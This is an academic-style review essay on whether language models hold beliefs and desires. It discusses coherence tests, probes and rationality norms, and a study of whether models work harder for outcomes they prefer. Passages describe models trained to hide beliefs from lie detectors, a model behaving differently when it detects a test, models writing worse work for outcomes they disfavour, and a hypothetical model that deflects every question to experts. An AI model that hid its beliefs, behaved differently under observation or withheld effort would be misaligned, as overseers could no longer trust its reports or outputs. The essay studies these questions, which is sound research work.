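The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the written answers, but most of that coherence seems to come from the constraint. Without the sign flip, the probabilities were less coherent than the written answers. This comparison is somewhat biased against the embeddings, because without the flip the information was spread over several of the ten numbers and Zhu and colleagues could use only one. Dividing each pair of written answers by its sum also removed nearly all the incoherence, without looking inside the model. One pair of zeros among the 480 would produce the remaining .002.

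The first number tracked how likely the events were, even though the training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's answers. It also took nearly opposite values for new events and their complements, so the embeddings of complementary questions must differ in a regular way. A method that had only memorised the training pairs would have failed on new ones, as the linear probe did.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may lose critical information when it writes out its probabilities. Their accuracy figures don't support this, because the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written ones and correlated with them at .90. A better test of internal coherence would use a relation that the training didn't impose. For example, the recovered probabilities of rolling a 5 and of rolling a 6 should add up to the recovered probability of rolling a 5 or a 6. Until a method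 passes a test like this, there is little reason to think a model's internal probabilities are more coherent than its answers.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and coherence is only one of them. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
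|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The values are mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | Values for capital cities are no better than guesses |
| Coherence | The values obey logic and the probability axioms, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded | "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets .9, and "The dog is to the left of the cup" gets .4 |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the values works across subjects | The direction that marks truths about cities marks falsehoods about numbers |
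| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output | Changing the representation changes no output |

They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because researchers can train a probe only on questions with known answers but want to use it on the others.

A representation can meet the first three criteria and fail the last. Suppose a developer trains a model further until it answers every question with "Please consult an expert". Its middle layers might still separate true medical claims from false ones, and a probe might read this information accurately, coherently and in the same way for every subject. But the model's answers would not depend on that information, so it would not guide the model as a belief does.

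Researchers can test whether a model uses its representation of truth by changing its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, and checked how the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed. If such changes reliably make the answers worse, the model was using the representation, at least for that task. It is harder to test whether a model uses the representation in general, because a belief can affect outputs in many ways. For example, having more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two models would write different things.

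### Probability, value and the role of belief

Goldstein thinks these representations fail the last criterion in a deeper way. People combine their beliefs and desires to estimate how attractive each action is, and this estimate guides their choice. A language model's output instead depends on how probable each token is. So on his view, neither token probabilities nor activations have the functional role that beliefs have in producing action. The same argument applies to the assent-based credences of Hofweber and colleagues.

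He concedes that a network could in principle develop credences and utilities internally and use them to set its token probabilities. Suppose its credence in rain is .3, having an umbrella adds 10 units of utility if it rains, and carrying one subtracts 1. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of .3 × 10 − 1 = 2, and leaving it has 0. If the network used these values as logits, the softmax would give "take it" a probability of .88. The decoding method would still pick an answer by its probability, but that probability would be based on expected utility.

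Goldstein replies that even this network would give incoherent answers in the casino, but this doesn't follow. With greedy decoding, a network whose logits were always the same expected values would have transitive preferences. It could also put nearly all the probability on the price that matched its credence, and reward training can concentrate probabilities like this.

The remaining disagreement is partly about whether belief requires desire. Goldstein's account requires something that plays the role of desire. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might have beliefs without desires, provided that accurate representations help explain its success. Reward training favours answers that receive more reward, but this doesn't show that the trained model calculates the value of each answer. To satisfy Goldstein's account, researchers would have to find a representation of value and show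 that changing it alters the model's choices as changing a desire would.

### Looking inside and observing behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A climber may believe an old rope would hold but plan as if it wouldn't. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while acceptances can change with the stakes. Both affect behaviour, occur in many domains and are fairly coherent, so a representation could meet all four criteria without being a belief.

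They propose observing how a model behaves as its training, instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history vary, and using the results to guide the search inside the model. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience in which nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask what feathers contribute. They accept internal methods but reject the idea that these methods can settle the question alone.

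Two recent studies support their concern. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to separate truths from falsehoods, particularly when both came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for these beliefs in their written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models merely instructed to lie did much worse on these models. A detector that used the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of .82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that appear in it. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

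One reason to look inside a model is that its behaviour is limited evidence of what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that credences are usually measured by offering people bets, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in its network. Herrmann and Levinstein also claim that models offer little behaviour to observe, but this claim is weaker now that models use tools, run code and send emails. Even so, a model might act differently when it detects a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, in which case observing it only during tests would mislead.

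Combining the two approaches could help researchers distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a model recommends the old rope for hanging a swing but not for climbing a cliff. It may have the same credence that the rope will hold in both cases but require more certainty for the cliff, or it may treat the rope as sound for the swing and unsound for the cliff. A probe validated across prompts and characters could help distinguish these possibilities. A value of .9 in both cases would favour a stable belief, while a drop from .9 for the swing to .4 for the cliff, with no new evidence about the rope, would favour acceptance.

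## Do norms of rationality apply to a system trained to predict text?

Failing a coherence test is a fault only in something that ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it breaks a norm of rationality that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such norm applies to it, as with a toaster. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they argue that base models are arational, but that training for truthfulness can make those norms apply to a model.

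### Truth as the aim of belief

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen, while someone who only imagines it has not. Philosophers say that belief aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether any of those states aim at truth.

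They think no norms of rationality apply to a base model. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict how texts continue, so its internal states function properly if they help with prediction. The network may form a picture of the world because this makes prediction easier. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text better, its inaccuracy would not need correcting. On this view, the network's states are not beliefs, even if they are accurate.

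Hofweber and colleagues make a similar argument about consistency. People learn from a world without contradictions, so contradictory beliefs must misrepresent it somewhere, but a base model learns from writers who contradict one another. Suppose admirers of an old letter discuss whether it is genuine, and the answer to "Is the letter genuine?" is "yes" in 60% of the texts containing that question. Sceptics write most of the texts containing "Is the letter a forgery?", and the answer is "yes" in 60% of those too. A base model predicts best by giving "yes" a probability of .6 after both questions, with an average penalty of 0.673 per question. The coherent probabilities .5 and .5 would raise the penalty to 0.693.

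Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model can acquire the aim of truth in several ways. Human raters can reward truthful answers, a camera can connect the model to its surroundings, or developers can select training texts because they are true. Training on texts that merely happen to be true is not enough, because the aim depends on what the model's states are supposed to do. Post-trained chatbots may therefore have beliefs and fall under norms of coherence.

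### The accuracy argument

The philosopher James Joyce gave a reason in 1998 why anyone who aims at truth should have credences that obey the probability axioms. The argument needs a measure of how far credences are from the truth, and Hofweber and colleagues use the Brier score, here added up over the claims rather than averaged. Suppose a model's credences are .6 that the letter is genuine and .6 that it isn't. One of these claims is true and the other false, so the score is

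(1 − .6)² + (0 − .6)² = .16 + .36 = .52

whichever is true. Credences of .5 and .5 score .25 + .25 = .50, which is closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved a version of the theorem mentioned earlier, so every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival like this. Coherent credences have no such rival on this measure. For example, any change to .5 and .5 that improves the score if the letter is genuine worsens it if the letter is forged. A Dutch book supports the same axioms on different grounds, by appealing to lost money rather than inaccuracy.

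The two probabilities of .6 are therefore the best predictions of the text and a needlessly inaccurate pair of credences.

Joyce's result depends on how one measures distance from the truth. The table compares credences in the three claims from the football example: that the Reds won, that the Blues won, and that one of them did. Each total is the same whatever the outcome of the match.

| Credences | Total squared distance | Total plain distance |
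|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (incoherent) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 (coherent) | .67 | 1.33 |

The coherent credences are always better when measured by squared distance, but the incoherent ones are always better when measured by plain distance. The usual reason for preferring squared distance is that it is a proper scoring rule, which means people expect their best score from reporting their actual credence. Someone with a credence of .4 who is scored by plain distance expects the best score from reporting 0.

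However, training need not use squared distance. If a model samples "yes" with probability c and "no" otherwise, its chance of answering wrongly is 1 − c when the claim is true and c when it is false, which is the plain distance between c and the truth. Rewarding each correct answer therefore favours 0, 0 and 1 in the football example, so such training could make token probabilities less coherent, as explained earlier. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that the norm comes from the aim of truth and not from how well training serves that aim, but then their argument gives no reason to expect training for truthfulness to produce coherence.

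Their case for logical consistency has a similar problem. They say that contradictory beliefs conflict with the aim of truth, and at least one of those beliefs must indeed be false. But as shown earlier, the contradictory answers "no, no, yes" about the match include more correct ones on average than any consistent set would. A norm of consistency is therefore justified only if avoiding a guaranteed error matters more than making fewer errors on average.

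### What raters and automatic checks reward

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If a misconception is common among raters, a model gets more reward by repeating it. They add that philosophers similarly worry that perception may connect people only to how things appear.

This comparison is a reasonable defence of the claim that a post-trained model can have beliefs, since people also learn from fallible senses and teachers. It does less to show that the model should be consistent, because raters contradict one another just as writers do. Suppose one group of raters approves "the letter is genuine" 60% of the time, and another group approves "the letter is a forgery" 60% of the time. The rewards are then as inconsistent as the texts were. If inconsistent texts exempt a base model from the norm of consistency,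 inconsistent ratings should exempt a post-trained model too.

A defender could say that a post-trained model's aim is truth because the purpose of the ratings is to judge truth, even if raters make mistakes, just as a badly calibrated thermometer is still supposed to show the temperature. But developers also pretrain base models as a step towards assistants that give true answers, so if developers' intentions are enough, base models may have the aim of truth too. If the aim instead depends on which outputs training reinforced, the post-trained model's aim is approval. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled what it takes for a state to have truth as its standard.

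Some rewards depend less on opinion. In mathematics and programming, developers can compare a final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, so a popular mistake gets no reward. The connection to truth is still imperfect, because faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer and faulty code can pass the tests. It is also narrow, because training on sums could make truth the aim of the internal states that help with sums, but this would extend to claims about old letters only if the model uses the same states for both.

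### Faithful learning or a failure of reason

A post-trained model still retains what it learned from inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that it is subject to conflicting requirements to model its training text and to be coherent. If it assigns a probability of .6 to both claims about the letter, it may have incoherent beliefs or may be correctly predicting inconsistent text, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

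Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe the same ambiguity for models that developers have edited to hold a new fact. If the model's other answers don't change to fit, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be modelling its training text instead of trying to be consistent. They also consider the view that a language model is like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for contradictions in its contents.

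One way to separate the explanations is to control the training text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model had learned only from consistent text, any inconsistency in its beliefs would be a failure of reason. Nobody can check whether the text that commercial models learn from is consistent, since even deciding whether a long list of simple logical formulas can all be true at the same time may take an impractical amount of computation. Researchers have therefore written artificial texts and trained small models on them from scratch.

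### Consistent authors, inconsistent models

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 items, such as tennis players by height, and wrote short texts that followed from this ranking. Every author was consistent, but they disagreed with one another. Betz and Richardson produced 120 collections of about 100,000 texts and trained a separate model on each collection. They measured a model's credence by the probability it assigned to "taller" or "shorter" in the gap between two names.

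Some models violated up to one in five transitivity constraints. Violation rates correlated at .54 with those in the authors' pooled opinions, so Betz and Richardson attribute the inconsistency to the voting problem described earlier.

Betz and Richardson's measure does not separate the two explanations of a contradiction, though. Suppose three authors had the rankings in Condorcet's example. A model that learned their votes would give a probability of 2/3 to each of three claims that can't all be true. Betz and Richardson would count this as a violation, because the two lowest credences in the set sum to more than 1. But the credences are coherent, because they correspond to a probability of 1/3 for each ranking. The contradiction would arise only when a decoding method picked an answer to each question.

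Betz and Richardson's follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), used 60 collections of texts, each by 15 consistent authors, and added tests of the probability axioms. The models' credences in a claim and its negation summed to 1. This was almost guaranteed, because "taller" and "shorter" were alternatives for the same gap, so their probabilities came from one softmax. Some models violated more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, but Betz and Richardson point out that the version of transitivity they tested is not an axiom of probability. The clearest failures were in conditional credences. For example, a model's credence in a claim could depend on the order in which it had read two other statements.

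In both studies, the researchers then had each model write out what followed from its strongest beliefs and trained it on the resulting text. In one group of models from the first study, this cut transitivity violations from about 15% to under 4%. In the second study, they also introduced a fact that contradicted what all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts accepted the fact and partly adjusted their other credences as Bayes' theorem requires, while models trained on the new fact alone became badly incoherent.

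Betz and Richardson see the gain in coherence from self-training as evidence that language models can be rational agents. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, these models are arational because they learned only to predict text. The self-training did not reward truth either, so on this account a model can become more coherent without being subject to a norm that requires coherence.

### Teaching a model noisy facts

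Hase and colleagues came closer to ordinary text by using facts about real people and places from the database Wikidata. For each of 100,000 facts, such as where a person studied, they wrote ten sentences, at least six of which gave the right answer. They added ten more that called the fact true or false in the same proportion, and sentences with "and", "or" and "not". They trained an 83-million-parameter model on these 204 million tokens, and it learned more than 90% of the facts. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to related sentences.

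| Relation between probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| The fact itself = "true" after the fact | .40 |
| "True" after A = 1 − "true" after not A | .22 |
| "True" after "A and B" = the product for A and B | .34 |
| "True" after "A or B" = the sum for A and B minus their product | .21 |

Some of these errors are not failures of reason. In the training text, sentences with "not" were always labeled correctly, but plain sentences sometimes weren't. If six of ten plain sentences about a fact called it true, a model that matched the frequencies exactly would give "true" a probability of .6 after the fact and 0 after its negation. These add up to .6 instead of 1, an error of .4 that comes from learning the text perfectly. The relations for "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent, and the axioms don't require independence.

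The comparison in the top row is fairer because the noise is the same on both sides, and the model did worst on it. However, half of the tested sentences contradicted the training text, so the model may never have seen a verdict on them. Hase and colleagues think the model memorised the sentences without learning what the logical words mean.

They also edited single facts by adjusting some of the model's weights until it completed one sentence in a new way. One edit changed the model's answer about which university the writer Grace Stone Coates had attended. Given the links between education and occupation in the training text, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model kept the old answer. Across all the edits that should have changed the answer about a linked fact, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

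Hofweber and colleagues say that no norm governs how a model should revise its beliefs after an edit, because an edit is not evidence the model responds to. They add that any coherence norms that apply to the model still apply afterwards. By their account, no such norms applied to this model, because it had learned only to predict text, some of it deliberately false. Its failure to adjust is therefore evidence about the editing method, not the model's rationality.

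They summarise the study more favourably, as a sign that a model's probabilities track how incoherent its training text is and that rational norms are therefore largely effective. The published paper doesn't support this. It doesn't compare texts with more and less contradiction, and it reports that the model violated basic axioms both before and after editing. Even if the probabilities did track the text's incoherence, the model would be succeeding at learning its data, which is the requirement that conflicts with coherence.

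### Later experiments and deployed models

More recent work supports the claim that pretraining does not optimize for truth as such. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and the possible errors. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, and smaller models showed no preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to differences in length. Pretraining can thus lead models to favour solutions that follow a rule over random errors, but they learn a consistent false rule about as well as a true one.

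*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) includes the kind of control that Hofweber and colleagues ask for. Its training text has biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom have conflicting biographies, and a second version of the text removes the conflicts. Giving the models trained on each version the same coherence tests would show how much incoherence the conflicts cause. This comparison would not completely isolate failures of reason, because both models start from a model already trained on other text.

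None of these experiments tested the kind of model that people use. The models of Hase and colleagues and of Betz and Richardson were small and learned artificial languages with very few kinds of sentence. Hase and colleagues note that theirs lacked basic logical abilities that larger models have, and Betz and Richardson leave open whether their explanation holds for large models. More importantly, none of the experiments trained a model for truthfulness, which is the step that is supposed to make the norms apply to it. A direct test would train a model on text with planted contradictions, then reward it for true answers and check whether the contradictions disappeared from its probabilities, including on questions that the rewards had not covered.

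## Does a coherence test show whether a model has beliefs or desires?

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want. For example, someone took an umbrella because they thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this folk psychology, and they call beliefs, desires and similar mental states attitudes. Coherence tests come from theories of rational belief and choice, but taking a pass as evidence that a model has attitudes, or a failure as evidence that it has none, requires further assumptions.

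### What a pass establishes

A representation theorem is a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probabilities, utilities or both would rationalise it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result about lotteries and Afriat's result about budgets are examples. In a blog post on "LLM psychology", the computer scientist Bryan Wilder cites a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that covers beliefs as well as desires. An agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it maximised average utility according to some set of probabilities, which we can then call its beliefs.

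The words "as if" matter because the theorem doesn't specify what produced the choices. Suppose a program always picks whichever of two outcomes comes first alphabetically. Given the 500 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' test, it would answer all 124,750 possible pairs without a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. But we wouldn't conclude from this that the program wants the outcomes it picks.

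A language model could similarly pass by repeating a ranking common in human writing. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes that included saving different numbers of people of different religions. For every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes in that list each saved 1,000 people, and the three lowest-ranked each saved one. Always preferring the larger number would produce much the same ranking. People also get many of their preferences from others, so a ranking learned from human writing doesn't rule out real desires. But a system that only predicts what people would choose can get the same score as one with desires.

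Coherent choices don't even determine which beliefs an agent has. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. It may have a credence of .5 in rain and value a dollar equally either way. Or it may have a credence of .25 in rain and value a dollar three times as much when it rains, since .25 × 3 equals .75 × 1. The agent would choose the same way between any two bets on the weather under either description. Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only under the assumption that a prize is worth the same whatever happens.

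### The dispute over the word "belief"

A decision theorist who calls these probabilities beliefs may mean only that they fit the choices. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) sketches a talk where the audience takes the word to mean more. The speaker wants to infer a model's utilities from the beliefs it reports and the medical decisions it makes. The audience objects that models don't have beliefs like people do. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation" and "risk representations", meets a new objection each time, and settles on "pseudo-probability vectors". The audience then objects to other terms, such as "scoring rule", and time runs out just after the speaker begins to state a finding.

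Hullman says in the comments that "belief" is the conventional term for an agent's probabilities in a decision problem, and that she has never seen anyone object to it for idealised rational agents. She says she isn't recommending casual use of the word. One commenter replies that "belief" implies a kind of consciousness and invites people to treat a model as a person.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "belief." A coherence test can show that some probabilities fit a model's answers. In folk psychology, a belief must also help explain what the believer does. None of the coherence tests bears on whether a model is conscious, which is a separate question.

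### What a failure establishes

People also violate the axioms. They sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers conclude from this that people use shortcuts in some situations, not that they can't judge such probabilities rationally. Whether a failed test counts against a model having beliefs or desires therefore depends on what those attitudes require, and philosophers disagree about that.

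Interpretationism is the view that a system has attitudes if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. Goldstein distinguishes stricter and more moderate versions. On the strictest version, to have credences and utilities is simply to make choices that fit the axioms of decision theory. A moderate interpretationist requires only that the credences and utilities explain most of what the system does, and allows local failures.

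Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism identifies a belief with a cluster of typical tendencies. Someone who believes a shop is shut will tend to stay away, say it is shut if asked, and be surprised to see a customer walk in. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor look instead for internal states that stand for things in the world and cause one another in roughly the ways folk psychology describes.

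| Theory | What attitudes require | What a failed coherence test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict interpretationism | Choices that satisfy all the axioms | The system has no beliefs or desires |
| Moderate interpretationism | Behaviour that attitudes explain better than the alternatives do | Attitudes explain the behaviour less well, but may still explain it best |
| Dispositionalism | Most of the tendencies typical of a belief or desire | Some of the typical tendencies are missing |
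| Representationalism | Internal states with the right content and the right causal role | Little, until someone finds out which internal states caused the failure |

Only the strict theory implies that a single failure of coherence rules out beliefs and desires. It also implies that people with intransitive preferences have neither, and Goldstein considers it too strong. He argues, however, that all of these theories require some minimum of coherence, and he suggests that for dispositionalists, being coherent as often as people are might be enough. But the alphabetical program is more coherent than any person, and GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people in Chen and colleagues' budget test. A high rate of coherence on one kind of task can't be enough to show that a model has beliefs or desires.

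### Do token probabilities explain the choices better?

Goldstein's main argument against attributing attitudes to language models is about how well those attitudes would explain the models' behaviour. He imagines an organism that maximises its expected utility in 95% of its decisions and chooses at random in the other 5%. "Expected utility plus noise" best explains its behaviour, so an interpretationist can say that it has beliefs and desires. People similarly tend to pursue what they want, though a few known biases sometimes distort this tendency.

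Goldstein thinks that language models' departures from expected utility follow from their token probabilities. The departures are not random noise, and no short list of biases accounts for them. On this view, someone who knows the token probabilities can describe exactly how the model selects its answers, and beliefs and desires add nothing to the explanation.

One reply is that a lower-level explanation need not displace a higher-level one. A complete description of someone's neurons might predict their movements better than their beliefs and desires do, but the person would still have them. Similarly, if a mechanism in the brain of Goldstein's organism generates the random choices, a scientist who understood that mechanism could predict every decision, including the 5%, but the organism would still have preferences.

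Token probabilities also leave much unexplained. Nobody knows a model's token probabilities for a new question until they run the model on it, so predicting the answer in advance requires some account of where the probabilities come from. Goldstein agrees that there is plenty to say about this. For the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, part of that account is a level of risk aversion, which sounds a lot like an attitude. They also measured a bias towards one answer label and separated it from the preference. This explains the choices by utilities and a specific bias, a pattern of explanation that Goldstein reserves for people.

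The reply works only if the higher-level description predicts well, which varies from case to case. In Goldstein's cycle example, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of .6. The ranking A-B-C predicts the sampled choices correctly with probabilities of .6, .6 and .4, an average of 53%. No ranking does better, and guessing would give 50%, so a preference ranking is almost useless here, while the token probabilities give 60%. In Zhou and Ackerman's tests, by contrast, fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Goldstein's argument is convincing for the model in his example, but it doesn't follow that real models are like it.

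### Boltzmann-rational choice

In a footnote, Goldstein leaves open another way to treat a model's choices as rational, called Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random but favours better options, with each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as in a softmax. The token probabilities for any single question fit this description if the logits are taken as the values, so the description rules anything out only if the same values must fit several questions.

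Suppose a model prefers a to b with odds of 3 to 1, and b to c with odds of 2 to 1. If it is Boltzmann-rational, its odds for a over c must be 6 to 1, a probability of about .86. For any Boltzmann-rational model, the odds for a over b, b over c, and c over a multiply to 1 (here 3 × 2 × 1/6). In Goldstein's cycle, each of the three odds is 1.5, so they multiply to about 3.4, and his example is not Boltzmann-rational.

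A Boltzmann-rational model can satisfy Goldstein's assumption of semantic coherence. It could draw its favourite from a, b and c with chances in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, then draw its second choice from the remaining two in the same way. These draws give every ranking a probability, and those probabilities imply exactly the odds above. With greedy decoding, the model would always rank a first, b second and c third. With sampling, three separate choices would form a cycle about 14% of the time, equally often in each direction. These choices reflect expected utility plus noise, and they come from semantically coherent token probabilities. Goldstein's argument therefore doesn't cover every model that meets his assumption.

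Boltzmann-rational choice can be tested in real models because it implies that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. In Buchanan and Foster's test, this was nearly true of Llama 3.1 8B but far from true of Gemma 4. Even a perfect fit would only be another way to represent the model's choices, since a program that drew its answers from a stored table of odds would fit just as well.

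### Evidence that doesn't depend on coherence

If neither passing nor failing a coherence test is decisive, other behaviour has to count too. Goldstein reaches a more open verdict with Benjamin Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They conclude that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires.

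The best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. An agent may divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has a belief about what is wrong with the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations: the goals come from the user, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a mix of competing tendencies instead of a single set of desires.

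The objection about where the goals come from is weak, because employees can also want to achieve goals that someone else gives them. A lack of memory between sessions doesn't rule out beliefs within a session either. The patchwork is a more serious problem. It is closely related to the fact that small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat.

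They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour. The second suggestion could easily end up explaining nothing because, as Wilder notes, any behaviour can be rationalised by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. But a goal of pleasing the user does predict that a model's answers should change with what the user seems to want and not with details that users don't care about. In Wasson and colleagues' test, reversing the order of two acts usually changed the results, and it is hard to see how that would please users.

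Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, find evidence of attitudes in how models use names. They start from the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. A program that replaced the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" could print "Plato was born in 1564", which nobody may have written before. The sentence is false but meaningful, and it gets its meaning from the human texts that supplied its words and structure.

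New names are harder to explain in this way. Suppose a model writes code that draws a small creature, calls it "Brindlewort", and goes on using the name correctly. The name can't have got its reference from the training text, because nobody had used it for this creature. The reference is easy to explain if the model intended to name the creature. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that models have attitudes. They stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness, intelligence or any particular internal state for having attitudes, and that even very simple creatures may have them.

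A critic could reply that the user makes "Brindlewort" a name by accepting it as one, or that the model has learned from human texts how people introduce names. Intentions also explain only one kind of behaviour here, and an interpretationist should want the same beliefs and desires to explain many kinds. Still, the example shows that one can argue that a model has attitudes without relying on ranked options or probabilities.

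Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing attitudes to models more generally. They examine the argument that a model lacks an ability because it fails some tasks that the ability should cover. Such failures count against the ability only if no other explanation, on which the model does have the ability, is equally good. For example, models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. This is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. Similarly, Hasan and colleagues' models may have misread "Is it not correct that A?" without having inconsistent beliefs about A.

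They conclude that everyday attributions of beliefs and desires to models are reasonable unless there is specific evidence against them, but that attributing consciousness calls for more caution. The rule for beliefs and desires is sensible for explaining what a model has just done in a conversation, but riskier for predicting how it will behave in a new situation, where a mistaken attribution could mislead.

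### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

If a model's choices between outcomes reveal its desires, it might do better work when good work would bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this prediction.

The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fitted utilities to these choices with the same kind of random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used. The models preferred to save more lives, and they valued people from sub-Saharan African countries well above people from western European ones.

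The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without knowing about the outcomes, and could declare a tie.

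Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether changing the prompt could change the quality of the model's work. They urged the model to make its best effort, called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", or linked success to something harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the first condition in each row, excluding ties.

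| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

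The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The 95% interval for the average is 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would probably be at most a third as large as the effect of the words "world-class". The average excludes ties, which made up 54% of these comparisons. Excluding them exaggerates any difference between the two sides, so it can't have hidden a larger effect.

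Zhou and Ackerman rule out several other explanations. Urging the models on improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably lead to larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences between outcomes are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. In a post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, they propose assuming by default that LLMs have no desires.

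The results support the narrower conclusion well, but the proposed default is harder to justify, partly because of how the models responded to harmful outcomes. They wrote worse texts when success would fund something terrible, even after the researchers had removed refusals. We would expect this if the models wanted to avoid those outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman treat it as a response that developers trained into the models. But training can produce a real aversion, just as teaching a child to be honest can produce a real dislike of lying.

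The main comparison contains a hint of the same effect. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps in utility, the judges favoured the text for the preferred outcome 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this came entirely from the political policies, apparently because the models did worse work for policies they ranked low, such as a national ban on abortion. The researchers singled out this group, one of ten, after seeing the data, so the result needs a separate test. If it held up, a model's ranking would predict which outcomes it does worse work for, even though it doesn't predict which ones it does better work for.

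The models may also have had a stronger desire to do what the user asked. The prompt told them to focus solely on the essay topic, and a writer who followed this instruction would ignore the sponsor. A desire to follow instructions would also explain why urging them on worked so well. A conscientious translator might work as carefully for a cause they don't care about as for one they love. The experiment had no human comparison group, a limitation noted in the post.

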